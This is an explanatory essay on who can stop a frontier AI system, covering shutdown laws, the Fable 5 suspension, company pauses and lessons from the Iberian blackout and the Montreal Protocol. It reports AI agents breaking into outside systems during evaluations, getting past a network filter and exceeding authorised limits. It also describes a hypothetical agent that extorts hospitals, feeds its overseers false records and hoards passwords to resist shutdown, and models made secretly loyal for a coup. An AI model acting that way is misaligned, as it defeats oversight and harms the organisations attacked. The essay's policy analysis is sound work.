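A drill shows that the switch works and that the right person answers the phone, but not whether that person would use the switch when it mattered. The Swiss financial supervisor had broad powers over Credit Suisse and had expressed concerns about the bank for years, but it never used its strongest powers, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. Rosenbacke and colleagues want people to face fewer bad consequences for saying no. On a Toyota production line, any worker can pull a cord that stops the factory, and nobody may punish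 them for it.

Outside evaluators need a different kind of protection. Anthropic has promised to give independent evaluators the same access as its employees, and cites bank supervision as a model. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that a bank does not pay its own supervisor, and that the supervisor can freeze a product or block a dividend as well as issue warnings. They propose paying evaluators from a fund that all the laboratories contribute to, and giving them the power to halt a short list of things, such as a training run above a certain size. As far as they can tell, no laboratory has yet described who outside the company can stop anything.

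OpenAI comes closest to having an outside check. The board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation has a Safety and Security Committee, whose members include Christiano. The committee can halt the release of a model under commitments that OpenAI made to the attorney general of Delaware in 2025. But it is not truly external, because the foundation controls the company and owns a large stake in it.

These people can do little if they get their information too late. Rosenbacke and colleagues ask laboratories to publish how long each new model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. Suppose a laboratory finishes a model every three months and a full review takes five. After fifteen months, the laboratory will have built five models, and a single review team will have finished checking two at most. Two teams would roughly keep up, but each review would still finish two months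 after the next model was ready. Rosenbacke and colleagues worry that a laboratory may start building on a model before anyone has resolved the problems in it. They don't treat any particular ratio of the two times as the point where people lose control.

### Who can stop what

Several organisations stand between a chip factory and a customer's billing complaint, and each can stop something different.

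| Actor | What it can stop | What it cannot easily see | What stopping costs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Sales of new chips, and support for old ones | What its customers run on the chips | Lost sales |
| Cloud provider | A customer's account, or a whole data centre | Whether a customer's agent has permission for what it is doing | Lost fees, and claims from customers it cut off wrongly |
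| Developer | Training, and every copy of the model on machines it controls | Copies elsewhere, and the effects of a deployer's agent | Revenue, and ground lost to rivals |
| Deployer | Its own agent's runs and passwords | How the developer trained the model, and faults that other deployers have found | The work the agent was doing |
| User | Their own use of the system | What the system does for or to anyone else | The service |
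| Government | Whatever the law lets it order the others to stop | Most of what happens inside companies, unless they report it | Economic damage, lawsuits, and blame for a false alarm |

Suppose the billing agent begins sending refunds to a stranger's bank account. The dental software company is best placed to notice, because it knows who its customers are, but it can stop only its own agent. The developer could stop the model everywhere at once, but the requests may look to it like ordinary refunds. The cloud provider sees mainly that some chips are busy. If the fault affected a thousand deployers, somebody would have to pass the information along the chain before anyone could stop it.

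The developer could also lose a lot of money if its model is shut down. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information that Anthropic entered agreements for up to $517 billion of computing power in the eleven months to August 2026. Many of these commitments run for years, and a model that is switched off brings in no revenue to pay for them.

A chip maker has limited power to stop an AI system. It can refuse to sell more chips, but those it has already sold will keep working. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, wrote in August 2025 that its chips had no kill switches and should not have them, because hackers could find and use them.

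The United States and China hold about 90% of the computing power in the world's top AI supercomputers, so their governments could together stop most training of new frontier models. Stopping a model that already exists would be harder. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) points out that running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so it can happen at many more sites, which are smaller and harder to notice.

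### When the developer cannot stop the system

Colgan and colleagues, a group of political scientists, asked how American authorities could cut the power to an AI system that had escaped its deployer's control. They concluded that neither federal nor state officials could do it quickly within the law. They list the available responses in order, starting with the most precise:

1. The developer or deployer detects the problem.
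2. One of them, or the cloud provider, disconnects the system from the network or cancels its passwords.
3. The developer shuts down the model.
4. The data centre's operator shuts down the building.
5. The authorities make network companies cut the connections.
6. The electricity company or the government cuts off the power.

In the paper's main example, a medium-sized firm licenses a frontier model, trains it further for commercial hacking work, and runs it on rented space in a data centre. Over several weeks, the resulting agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals, and demands money that it describes as consulting fees. It gives the firm false records, so the firm's monitoring doesn't reveal the break-ins. It has also created so many passwords for itself that nobody has a full list of the ones to cancel. The developer can't shut it down, because the licence gives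 the developer no control over the altered model or the machines.

That leaves the data centre's operator. If it refuses or nobody can reach it, a court could order it to act, but that takes time. Cutting the network means contacting many private companies, and a single missed connection may be enough for the agent. Cutting the mains electricity may do nothing at first, because data centres have their own backup power. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent cases in which data centres kept running after losing their grid connection.

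The scenario deliberately involves a moderately dangerous system, because officials might quickly set legal obstacles aside in a disaster that threatened a whole country, but would hesitate to do so for an agent that was extorting money from a few hundred organisations. The analysis also assumes that the agent can't quickly restart elsewhere. If it can, cutting the power to one building is unlikely to work.

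A capable agent could also make all the listed responses fail together, for example by deceiving the people responsible for them. In this example, the agent has corrupted the hacking firm's monitoring, so the firm's records look normal and it has no reason to call anyone. The developer, the data centre and the courts all respond late because they depend on that one company to detect the problem.

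### Why leave the decision to anyone but the developer?

A developer knows its model best and can usually stop it fastest, but it doesn't bear all the harm the model could do if left running. Suppose stopping a model would cost the developer $50 million, and leaving a faulty one running would do $1 billion of harm, of which the developer would pay $200 million. The developer expects to save money by stopping only if it thinks the chance of a fault is above 25%. Counting everyone's losses, stopping is worthwhile above 5%. An outsider with the power to order a stop is most useful when the chance is between 5% and 25%, because the developer then has a financial reason to keep running a model that should be stopped.

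Officials have the opposite problem, because somebody else loses the $50 million if they order a shutdown, but they get the blame if they don't and a disaster follows. They may therefore prefer to stop the model at 1%. A law that gives officials this power must specify how much evidence they need and who can overrule them.

### California's two attempts

California matters because many of the largest AI companies are based there. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, a bill covering models that took more than $100 million of computing power to train. According to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, the bill would have required developers to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown". This meant halting a model's training, as well as the model itself and any modified versions, wherever the developer controlled them. The requirement did not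 cover copies on other people's machines.

The bill left developers to specify when they would carry out a full shutdown, though the state's attorney general could have asked a court to intervene. OpenAI, Meta, Google and Hugging Face publicly criticised the bill, according to *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'* (Jackson, 2025). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. *Newsom creates panel on AI safety regulation, suggests possible ‘kill switch’* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that he worried the bill would stifle innovation and that the smaller models it exempted could be dangerous.

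SB 1047's shutdown requirement might not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI could already stop its agents. The bill was mostly about technical control. A later California law, SB 53, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services but does not let that office order an AI system stopped.

On 18 September 2026, Newsom ordered state officials to consult experts and recommend changes to the law by 16 November. His order did not require any company to install a kill switch. The officials' report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, proposes letting the state order an immediate shutdown. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control. A shutdown order would take effect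 at once, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and withdraw the order once the danger had passed.

The report would make the developer responsible for acting first. The state would step in only if the company could not or would not contain the danger, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*. Companies would have to prepare shutdown plans with their cloud providers, covering how to halt training, disable agents and restrict access. Independent specialists would regularly test whether a model could resist a shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers.

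In October, Colgan and colleagues had criticised policy proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how anyone would carry out the decision. The tested plans partly address this criticism, but they would probably not help with the hacking firm's agent, because the developer in that example has no control over the machines. Al Bayan notes that the report itself acknowledges how hard it would be to disable models already running on independent servers.

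Officials would also need to hear about a danger in time. California wants to shorten the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. A shorter deadline would help once a company understood what it had found, but it would have made little difference in May and June, when OpenAI had seen several signs of trouble but had not recognised them as one incident.

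Auditors could supply some of the missing information, but companies currently choose and pay them. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories so that they can keep working with them. The report suggests that the state might instead assign auditors to companies and revoke the licences of auditors that are not independent enough.

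None of this is law. In late November, Newsom said that his administration had drafted a bill, and he asked legislators to pass it within 30 days, before he leaves office (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation in January (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026).

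If the bill passes, an order to the developer will reach systems that cutting off electricity in California would not. A company in San Francisco can send a command to halt its model in a Virginia data centre, where California's officials have no authority over the power lines.

### Europe, Britain and Washington

Under the European Union's AI Act, the people who oversee a high-risk AI system must be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. "High-risk" refers mainly to the system's use, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets a loan, so the dental software company's billing agent would probably not count. The button would halt one system at one deployer, while the underlying model would keep running for everybody else. In July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for most systems and to August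 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws already cover.

The Act gives the European Commission broader powers over general-purpose models, which it has been able to use since August 2026. The Commission can ask a developer to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the European market or recall it, and can fine a developer that does not comply up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. This could stop European customers from using a model, but it would not halt the model in an American laboratory, where OpenAI's agents were running when they broke into Hugging Face.

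The British government has rejected a kill switch. In an emergency, ministers could make temporary regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, but no government used that power in the Act's first twenty years, even during the Covid-19 pandemic. British regulations would also have little effect on models that run in other countries.

President Donald Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord in Washington on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. An auditor might give a board information it lacked, but the company would still decide whether to stop.

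Members of Congress also proposed an emergency shutdown power in November. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* warns that such powers assume somebody can recognise an imminent catastrophe. Imminence is especially hard to judge when an agent may be hiding what it is doing. The OpenAI staff who let the evaluation continue had far better access to the evidence than any state official would have.

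### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

An order from the American government has already led a company to withdraw AI models. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had released Fable 5 that week, and Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it would have to disable both models for all its customers to be sure of complying.

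The government was worried about a way to bypass the safeguards that limit what Fable 5 will do in cybersecurity. A trusted partner had found it, and CNN identified the partner as Amazon, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic said the weakness was narrow and did not justify recalling a product available to hundreds of millions of people. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* reports that two days earlier the company had called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, but that it complained this order did not follow principles of fair, fact-based regulation.

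Commerce restored selected American organisations' access to Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 the next day, after most customers had been without it for nearly three weeks. In return, the company promised to deter and address security risks and to work with the government on standards for future models, according to Ghaffary and Eastland in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*.

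This was the first known time the United States had used export controls on a particular frontier model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The case shows that an official can get a model withdrawn within hours, without involving a court, when the developer runs it centrally and chooses to comply. The same letter could not have recalled copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

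The order was also imprecise. It covered only foreign nationals, but Americans lost the model too because Anthropic did not try to sort its customers by nationality. The order did not forbid Anthropic's American staff from running the model or training a new one. If the danger had been an agent attacking other companies from inside the laboratory, as at OpenAI, a ban on foreign users would not have stopped it.

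The order does quite well on the four-part test. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed it, the date and minute are public, and the stop worked. But the letter did not explain the national security concern in any detail, and Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence. An arrangement can therefore identify who is in charge without giving anyone a way to judge whether the decision was right. California's proposal would at least bring the evidence before a judge.

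### Pauses that the companies chose

The companies themselves decided to make the later stops of 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describe the August stops. Reuters and the Press Trust of India reported the September ones.

| Company and stop | What prompted it | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI paused some training of its latest models, which it announced on 18 August | The attack on Hugging Face | Two weeks, though its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August |
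| Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training tasks, which it announced on 31 August | Its own models' break-ins during evaluations | Several weeks |
| OpenAI paused work on its most capable models in late September | An agent in training got past a network filter and questioned an outside chatbot | Until OpenAI was confident in new safeguards |
| OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests | Indefinitely |

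After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own evaluations. It found three cases, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had reached the internet and got into the systems of real organisations, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. OpenAI's disclosure therefore gave Anthropic the information it needed to stop, without any official ordering the search.

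OpenAI's September announcement shows how hard it can be to tell what a stop covers. The company said it would pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. Inference means running a finished model. If "with tool-use" applies to everything in the list, OpenAI could have kept training models without tools. News reports described the announcement simply as a pause in training. Accounts of the cause also differed somewhat, with the Associated Press linking the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites.

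These pauses are good evidence that companies can stop expensive work when something has visibly gone wrong. They are weaker evidence of what companies would do when the signs of trouble are less clear, because decisions to carry on rarely make the news. The one such decision that became public, on 27 June, was wrong. In three of the four cases in the table, the trouble had also reached a system outside the company before the pause. The exception is GPT-6.1 Astra, where OpenAI acted on test results before the public could use the model.

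Hardly anyone outside OpenAI could have forced the training pauses. California had no power to order a shutdown, and the European Commission's powers apply to models on the European market. The Commerce Department might have written another letter barring foreign nationals, including OpenAI's foreign staff, but American employees could have continued the training. A court could have ordered a halt if someone had sued and persuaded a judge in time. California's attorney general sued OpenAI over its agents' cyberattacks, but not until November.

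More people could have blocked the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee had that power, the Commerce Department could have tried export controls again, and the European Commission could have moved to keep the model out of Europe. In June, at the government's request, OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to partners that the administration had approved, although no published law required it to. OpenAI said that such oversight should not become the long-term default. Outsiders therefore have the most influence when a company wants to sell a model and the least while it is training and testing one, which is when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

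## Does dividing control among many actors make AI safer?

When OpenAI paused work on its most capable models in September 2026, every other developer was free to carry on. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that each AI company can slow its own work but not the work of others, and that the same is true of countries. They also describe a rocket launch, where any station can hold the rocket by answering "no-go". Control is divided in both cases, but one cautious person can keep everybody safe by holding the rocket, while a cautious AI company cannot stop a careless one from endangering everybody.

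### One objection or unanimous restraint

Suppose five people check the dental software company's billing agent, any of them can stop it, and each has a 50% chance of noticing a given fault. All five will miss the fault only about 3% of the time (0.5^5). Now suppose ten developers could each release a dangerous model, and each has a 90% chance of holding back. All ten will hold back only about 35% of the time (0.9^10). Each developer is much more reliable than each checker, but the developers do far worse as a group because it takes only one of them to release a dangerous model.

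Both figures assume that the actors succeed or fail independently. Checkers often don't, because they read the same logs, use the same model or answer to the same manager. Suppose all five checkers rely on the agent's logs, the agent leaves 40% of faults out of them, and each checker catches five-sixths of the rest. Each still catches half of all faults, but the five together now catch only about 60%, and adding more checkers would not raise that limit. Someone who looked at customers' bank statements instead might catch some of the faults missing from the logs.

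For the developers, acting alike can help. If all ten always make the same decision, because they obey the same law or trust the same safety test, they all hold back 90% of the time, compared with 35% if they decide separately. But competition can also push them all toward going ahead, since a developer that expects its rivals to go ahead has less reason to wait. If this lowers each developer's chance of holding back to 80%, and they otherwise decide separately, all ten hold back only 11% of the time.

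Letting anyone stop a system also produces false alarms. If each of the five checkers wrongly objects to 5% of the agent's sound runs, again independently, together they will stop about 23% of those runs. The company can reduce false alarms by requiring more than one objection, but it will then miss more faults.

| Objections needed to stop the agent | Share of faults caught | Share of sound runs stopped |
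|---|---|---|
| One | 97% | 23% |
| Two | 81% | 2% |
| Three | 50% | 0.1% |

It makes sense to let a single objection stop a rocket launch, because a day's delay does very little harm compared with an explosion. A hospital that depends on its AI system might prefer to require two objections before shutting it down.

### The unilateralist's curse

Developers can fail to hold back even if all of them have good intentions. In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) consider a group in which any member can take a step that affects all the others. They show that if each member wants what is best for everyone but acts on their own judgement, someone will take the step more often than is best.

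This happens because the most optimistic member decides for the whole group. Suppose releasing a model would do one unit of harm overall, and each developer's estimate of its value has a bell-curve error with a standard deviation of one unit. A single developer will mistakenly think the release beneficial about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one developer thinks so is 58% with five developers and 82% with ten, even though none of them is greedier or more careless than the single developer. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Unilateralist's curse* gives the introduction of rabbits to Australia as a real example.

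Bostrom and his co-authors propose a principle of conformity, which discourages people from acting alone in such cases. People might instead vote, talk to the others first, or defer to what most of the group thinks. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* replies that even the principle's proponents concede that history does not clearly support it. Many scientists and reformers were right to ignore the majority. But people could usually abandon a reform that turned out badly, whereas nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published. The case for conformity is therefore much stronger for open-weight releases than for new ideas in general.

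Developers can also weaken the curse by learning from one another's restraint, as *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* discusses. A developer would have good reason to doubt its own optimism if it knew that nine competitors had built similar models and decided not to release them. But companies rarely announce these decisions, so the developer may think it is ahead of its competitors.

The unilateralist's curse also applies to shutdowns. If any one of many people can switch off a service that others need, the most pessimistic of them decides whether it stays on. This is why a rule that requires only one objection stops so many sound runs.

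### Fewer hands

With fewer developers, it would be less likely that one of them fails to hold back. If two developers each hold back with probability 0.9, independently of each other, both will do so 81% of the time. A central authority could also respond faster, since it would not have to find and persuade the owners of a thousand machines while an agent spread. Governments take the same approach to nuclear weapons, limiting access to them for safety.

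Concentrated control is dangerous if the wrong people have it. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought describe how a small group could use AI to seize a country. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. Insiders at an AI developer could make a model secretly loyal to themselves, and it would stay loyal to them when an army or a ministry started using it. Or a few people could have sole access to systems far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy or designing weapons.

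People who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate. If a coup needs 100 officers and each independently has a 95% chance of obeying, the chance that all of them obey is only 0.6%. The probabilities multiply as they do for the ten developers, but here the result protects the public. Replacing the officers with obedient machines removes that protection. Corrigibility does not help and may make matters worse, because a model that never resists its overseers will not resist overseers who are planning a coup.

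People who want a strong central authority generally recognize that it could be abused. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty that would postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades. It acknowledges that the treaty would create some opportunities for authoritarian rule, but argues that there would be more without it. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports a related objection to government kill switches from Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company. He calls the regulator a single point of failure and complains that people worry about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who would hold the switch.

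These arguments are about different powers, so a country can act on both. It can limit how many organisations build the most dangerous systems, to guard against a careless developer, and let several independent bodies stop those systems, to guard against a tyrant or a negligent official. Suppose each developer has a 10% chance of trying to make a dangerous release, and each checker with the power to block it has a 50% chance of noticing. The table gives the chance that at least one dangerous release gets through, if everyone acts independently.

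| | One checker for each developer | Five checkers for each developer |
|---|---|---|
| Ten developers | 40% | 3% |
| Two developers | 10% | 0.6% |

With these invented figures, adding checkers does more good than removing developers, and it gives nobody new power to build anything. But it works only if the checkers have authority over every developer, including those in other countries, and don't all rely on the same evidence.

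### The Iberian blackout

Many operators share control of an electricity grid, and it normally works well. At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the grid in mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed, cutting off nearly 60 million people. In March 2026, ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's electricity network operators, published the official *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal*. The report describes the blackout as Europe's most severe in over 20 years and finds no single cause.

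The voltage rose too high. Power plants can hold voltage down by absorbing reactive power, which flows back and forth in the lines without doing useful work. They also disconnect automatically when the voltage threatens their equipment. But a plant that disconnects stops absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rises further and the next plant disconnects. The first large loss was 355 megawatts in Granada at 12:32:57. Another 727 megawatts disconnected in Badajoz 19 seconds later, and 928 more across several provinces a second after that. According to ENTSO-E's first account (2025), the whole system was down by 12:33:24.

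The plants together brought down the grid by each protecting its own equipment. Automatic systems disconnected some customers, as they had in Britain in 2019, but this could not stop a collapse caused by excess voltage.

Several actors could have helped to control the voltage:

- Many wind and solar plants could have adjusted to changes in voltage, but the rules did not require them to. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) notes that the Spanish grid operator had spotted this gap and was waiting for the regulator to approve a change.
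- Some conventional power stations did not absorb as much reactive power as the rules required, and it cost them nothing to fall short.
- Many plants had protection settings that broke the rules or did not suit the needs of the grid.
- The grid operator had equipment that could lower the voltage, but staff switched it on by hand. About 58% of its capacity was connected at 12:32, and there was no time to connect the rest.

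Earlier that day, the French and Spanish operators had followed an agreed procedure to calm swings in power and voltage. It worked, but it also raised the voltage, which stayed within normal limits. Everyone involved could have defended their own part. PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* records that the Spanish operator, Red Eléctrica, denied any wrongdoing. The panel had no mandate to assign blame. The blackout was a case of the problem of many hands, and those involved had 27 seconds to solve it.

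The restoration went much better. Safety devices had cut the lines to France and Morocco during the collapse, so the rest of Europe kept its power and could help. A line from France was live again 11 minutes after the blackout, and one from Morocco about 20 minutes later. Hydroelectric plants in Spain started up without outside power. Two Portuguese plants did the same, but only in the late afternoon, after earlier attempts had failed. Portugal's transmission network was complete again just after midnight and Spain's at about four in the morning. Red Eléctrica (2025) reports that it had restored 99.95% of demand by seven.

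The operators' incentives partly explain the difference. Nobody gained from leaving the grid down, and the French operator could help without weakening itself. Before the blackout, by contrast, the owner of a power station had to spend money to support the voltage and lost nothing by doing it badly. The operators had also prepared for restarting a dead grid, and each could see whether a line was live.

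The blackout investigation was also much more thorough than anything AI companies have faced. European law required a panel, which had 49 members and was led by people from operators that the blackout had not affected. The investigation took almost eleven months, whereas the three outside researchers who investigated the attack on Hugging Face had six days at OpenAI.

### The Montreal Protocol

It is harder for many actors to hold back together than to repair damage together, because each may gain by leaving the work to others. In 1987, governments agreed in Montreal to limit chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet radiation. These chemicals do the same damage wherever they are released, as the OECD points out, so no country could protect itself alone.

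To illustrate the difficulty with invented figures, suppose that 20 countries make CFCs. Stopping would cost each country 10, and each country's production does 100 in damage, spread evenly over all 20. A country that stops loses 10 but spares itself only 5 in damage, so it has reason to carry on. If all 20 carry on, each saves 10 but suffers 100 in damage. If countries that carry on also lose 6 in trade, carrying on costs each of them 11 (5 in damage plus 6 in trade), and stopping becomes the better choice.

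The protocol did restrict trade with countries that stayed out. According to the Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story*, only 46 countries ratified it at first, but they included all the major producers, and every country had joined by 2009. Richer members paid poorer members' costs and gave them more time. The International Science Council reports that all 142 developing countries had phased out CFCs and several related chemicals by 2010.

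The Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* explains that members also had to report their production and trade every year and review the limits at least every four years. These reviews let governments start with modest cuts and deepen them later. Scientists could check for cheating by sampling the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, were rising again, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions then fell.

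Some of this success was luck. *The success and failure of the Montreal Protocol* reports that the major producers backed a phase-out only after they had found substitutes. The American company DuPont was well placed to sell the substitutes, so it pushed for regulation. Japan, France, Italy, Britain and the Soviet Union, also major producers, had opposed it.

A commenter on Tom Dlal's Effective Altruism Forum posts calls ozone depletion an exceptionally easy problem and a poor guide to AI, because a few companies made the chemicals in a few factories and could easily replace them. A reply points out that only a handful of laboratories make frontier AI models, and that solving the ozone problem still required a joint decision. Both are right. The comparison with AI holds best for the small number of producers and worst for the easy substitute.

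### Proposals to slow down together

On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026). They were asking for the means to slow down, which is easier to support than a slowdown. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter.

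Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, went further in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, worried that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents like OpenAI's might be able to take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the same continuous access as its employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress.
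3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first, which it could do alone. The second needs government help, partly because some forms of coordination between the companies would be legally difficult. Amodei thinks even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk, because today's models, unlike those of 2023, are capable enough for researchers to learn from their failures.

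Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk also endorsed the essay, though he thought companies were more likely to hold back new models from the public than to slow their research. Holding back releases would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face.

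President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's newsletter post *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. China's *Global Times* called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. So neither government sees AI as a shared problem that nobody gains from prolonging, which is how the French and Spanish grid operators saw the blackout. The two governments did agree in September to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. It could help one country stop an agent that had escaped from the other, but it doesn't require either country to restrain its own AI development.

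### Whether cheating would be visible

Air sampling cannot detect a secret training run, but AI Frontiers argues that the United States and China could check on each other without futuristic technology by giving auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies. This may well be enough technically. But Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (March 2026) holds that China cannot accept outside access to confidential weights and training, which such auditors would probably need. The report adds that the United States has no incentive to bind its AI industry by treaty when it could regulate the industry at home.

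Rivals have accepted intrusive inspections before. In an example from Rosenbacke and colleagues, the Americans and Soviets agreed in 1987 to inspect each other's missile sites. AI inspections could give away much more than a rough count of missiles does, because an inspector who can read a model's weights might be able to copy the model. Inspectors who could see only how many chips were running, and for how long, would threaten commercial secrets much less. They could check whether developers were obeying a limit on the size of training runs, but not whether a developer was training its agents carelessly.

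Even friendly evaluators have had trouble getting full access. Six METR researchers have worked inside Anthropic since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes this in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, but writes that the laboratories are not giving evaluators the full access they promised, because they also want to protect their intellectual property. The evaluators also have no power yet to stop anything, unlike the five checkers who could each stop the billing agent.

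### What would make holdouts join

The United States already restricts sales of advanced chips to China, much as the Montreal Protocol limited trade with countries outside it, but countries could escape the Protocol's limits by joining. Amodei wants the United States to seek China's cooperation on safety while "holding the line on export controls", so China would face the same restrictions whether it cooperated or not. Relaxing the controls would give China a reason to join a slowdown, but it would also provide the computing power that the slowdown was meant to limit. CFC negotiators had an easier task, because ordinary trade did not help anyone make CFCs in secret.

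Companies have no obvious substitute for more capable AI either. The leading developers may still gain from a slowdown, just as DuPont gained from the ban on CFCs. Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei should not set the pace, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when he called for restraint. Le Pogam similarly expects that rules only large companies can afford to follow will protect those companies from competition. DuPont's example suggests that a company's stake in a rule is not a good reason to reject the rule and can even help get it passed, but that stake is a reason to have somebody else write the rule.

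### Developments since October

On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. It also paused the general release of new frontier models, though it had released two earlier that month, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno. It now waits 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model to make future ones more capable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asks Congress to require such a wait, so that AI cannot build its own successors faster than people can examine them. The proposed law would set a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days and let the government block unsafe models, Common Dreams reports.

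One would expect a gap like the one between Anthropic's 14 days and the proposed 90 if a company bears the losses from its own restraint but shares the benefit with everyone. Amodei calls even the six-week delay "very substantial", because leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. He puts their lead over Chinese models at six to twelve months at most. If a laboratory trained two generations of models a year and waited 90 days after each, it would lose up to six months of its newest models' help with research every year. Progress would slow by less than that, since people and older models could keep working, but the potential delay helps explain why fear of China is so prominent in the debate. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is large enough to make competition with China a weaker objection to waiting than Amodei supposes.

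A national law would still be valuable without China, because it would replace several American companies' separate decisions with one. Punto Informatico suggests that Congress is more likely to pass such a law once Democrats take control in January. However, Trump could veto it. He could also veto the permanent ban on superintelligence that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want instead.

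Chatham House observes that lasting international rules have more often followed a disaster than anticipated one. Governments agreed on nuclear safety rules after Chernobyl and on stricter banking rules after the 2008 financial crisis. The Montreal Protocol is a partial exception, because governments agreed to it two years after scientists found the hole in the ozone layer but before the hole had harmed many people. The attack on Hugging Face was a similarly mild warning, and so far it has led to evaluators, a hotline and some voluntary delays. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, and no American law requires it to wait before using them to build the next one.
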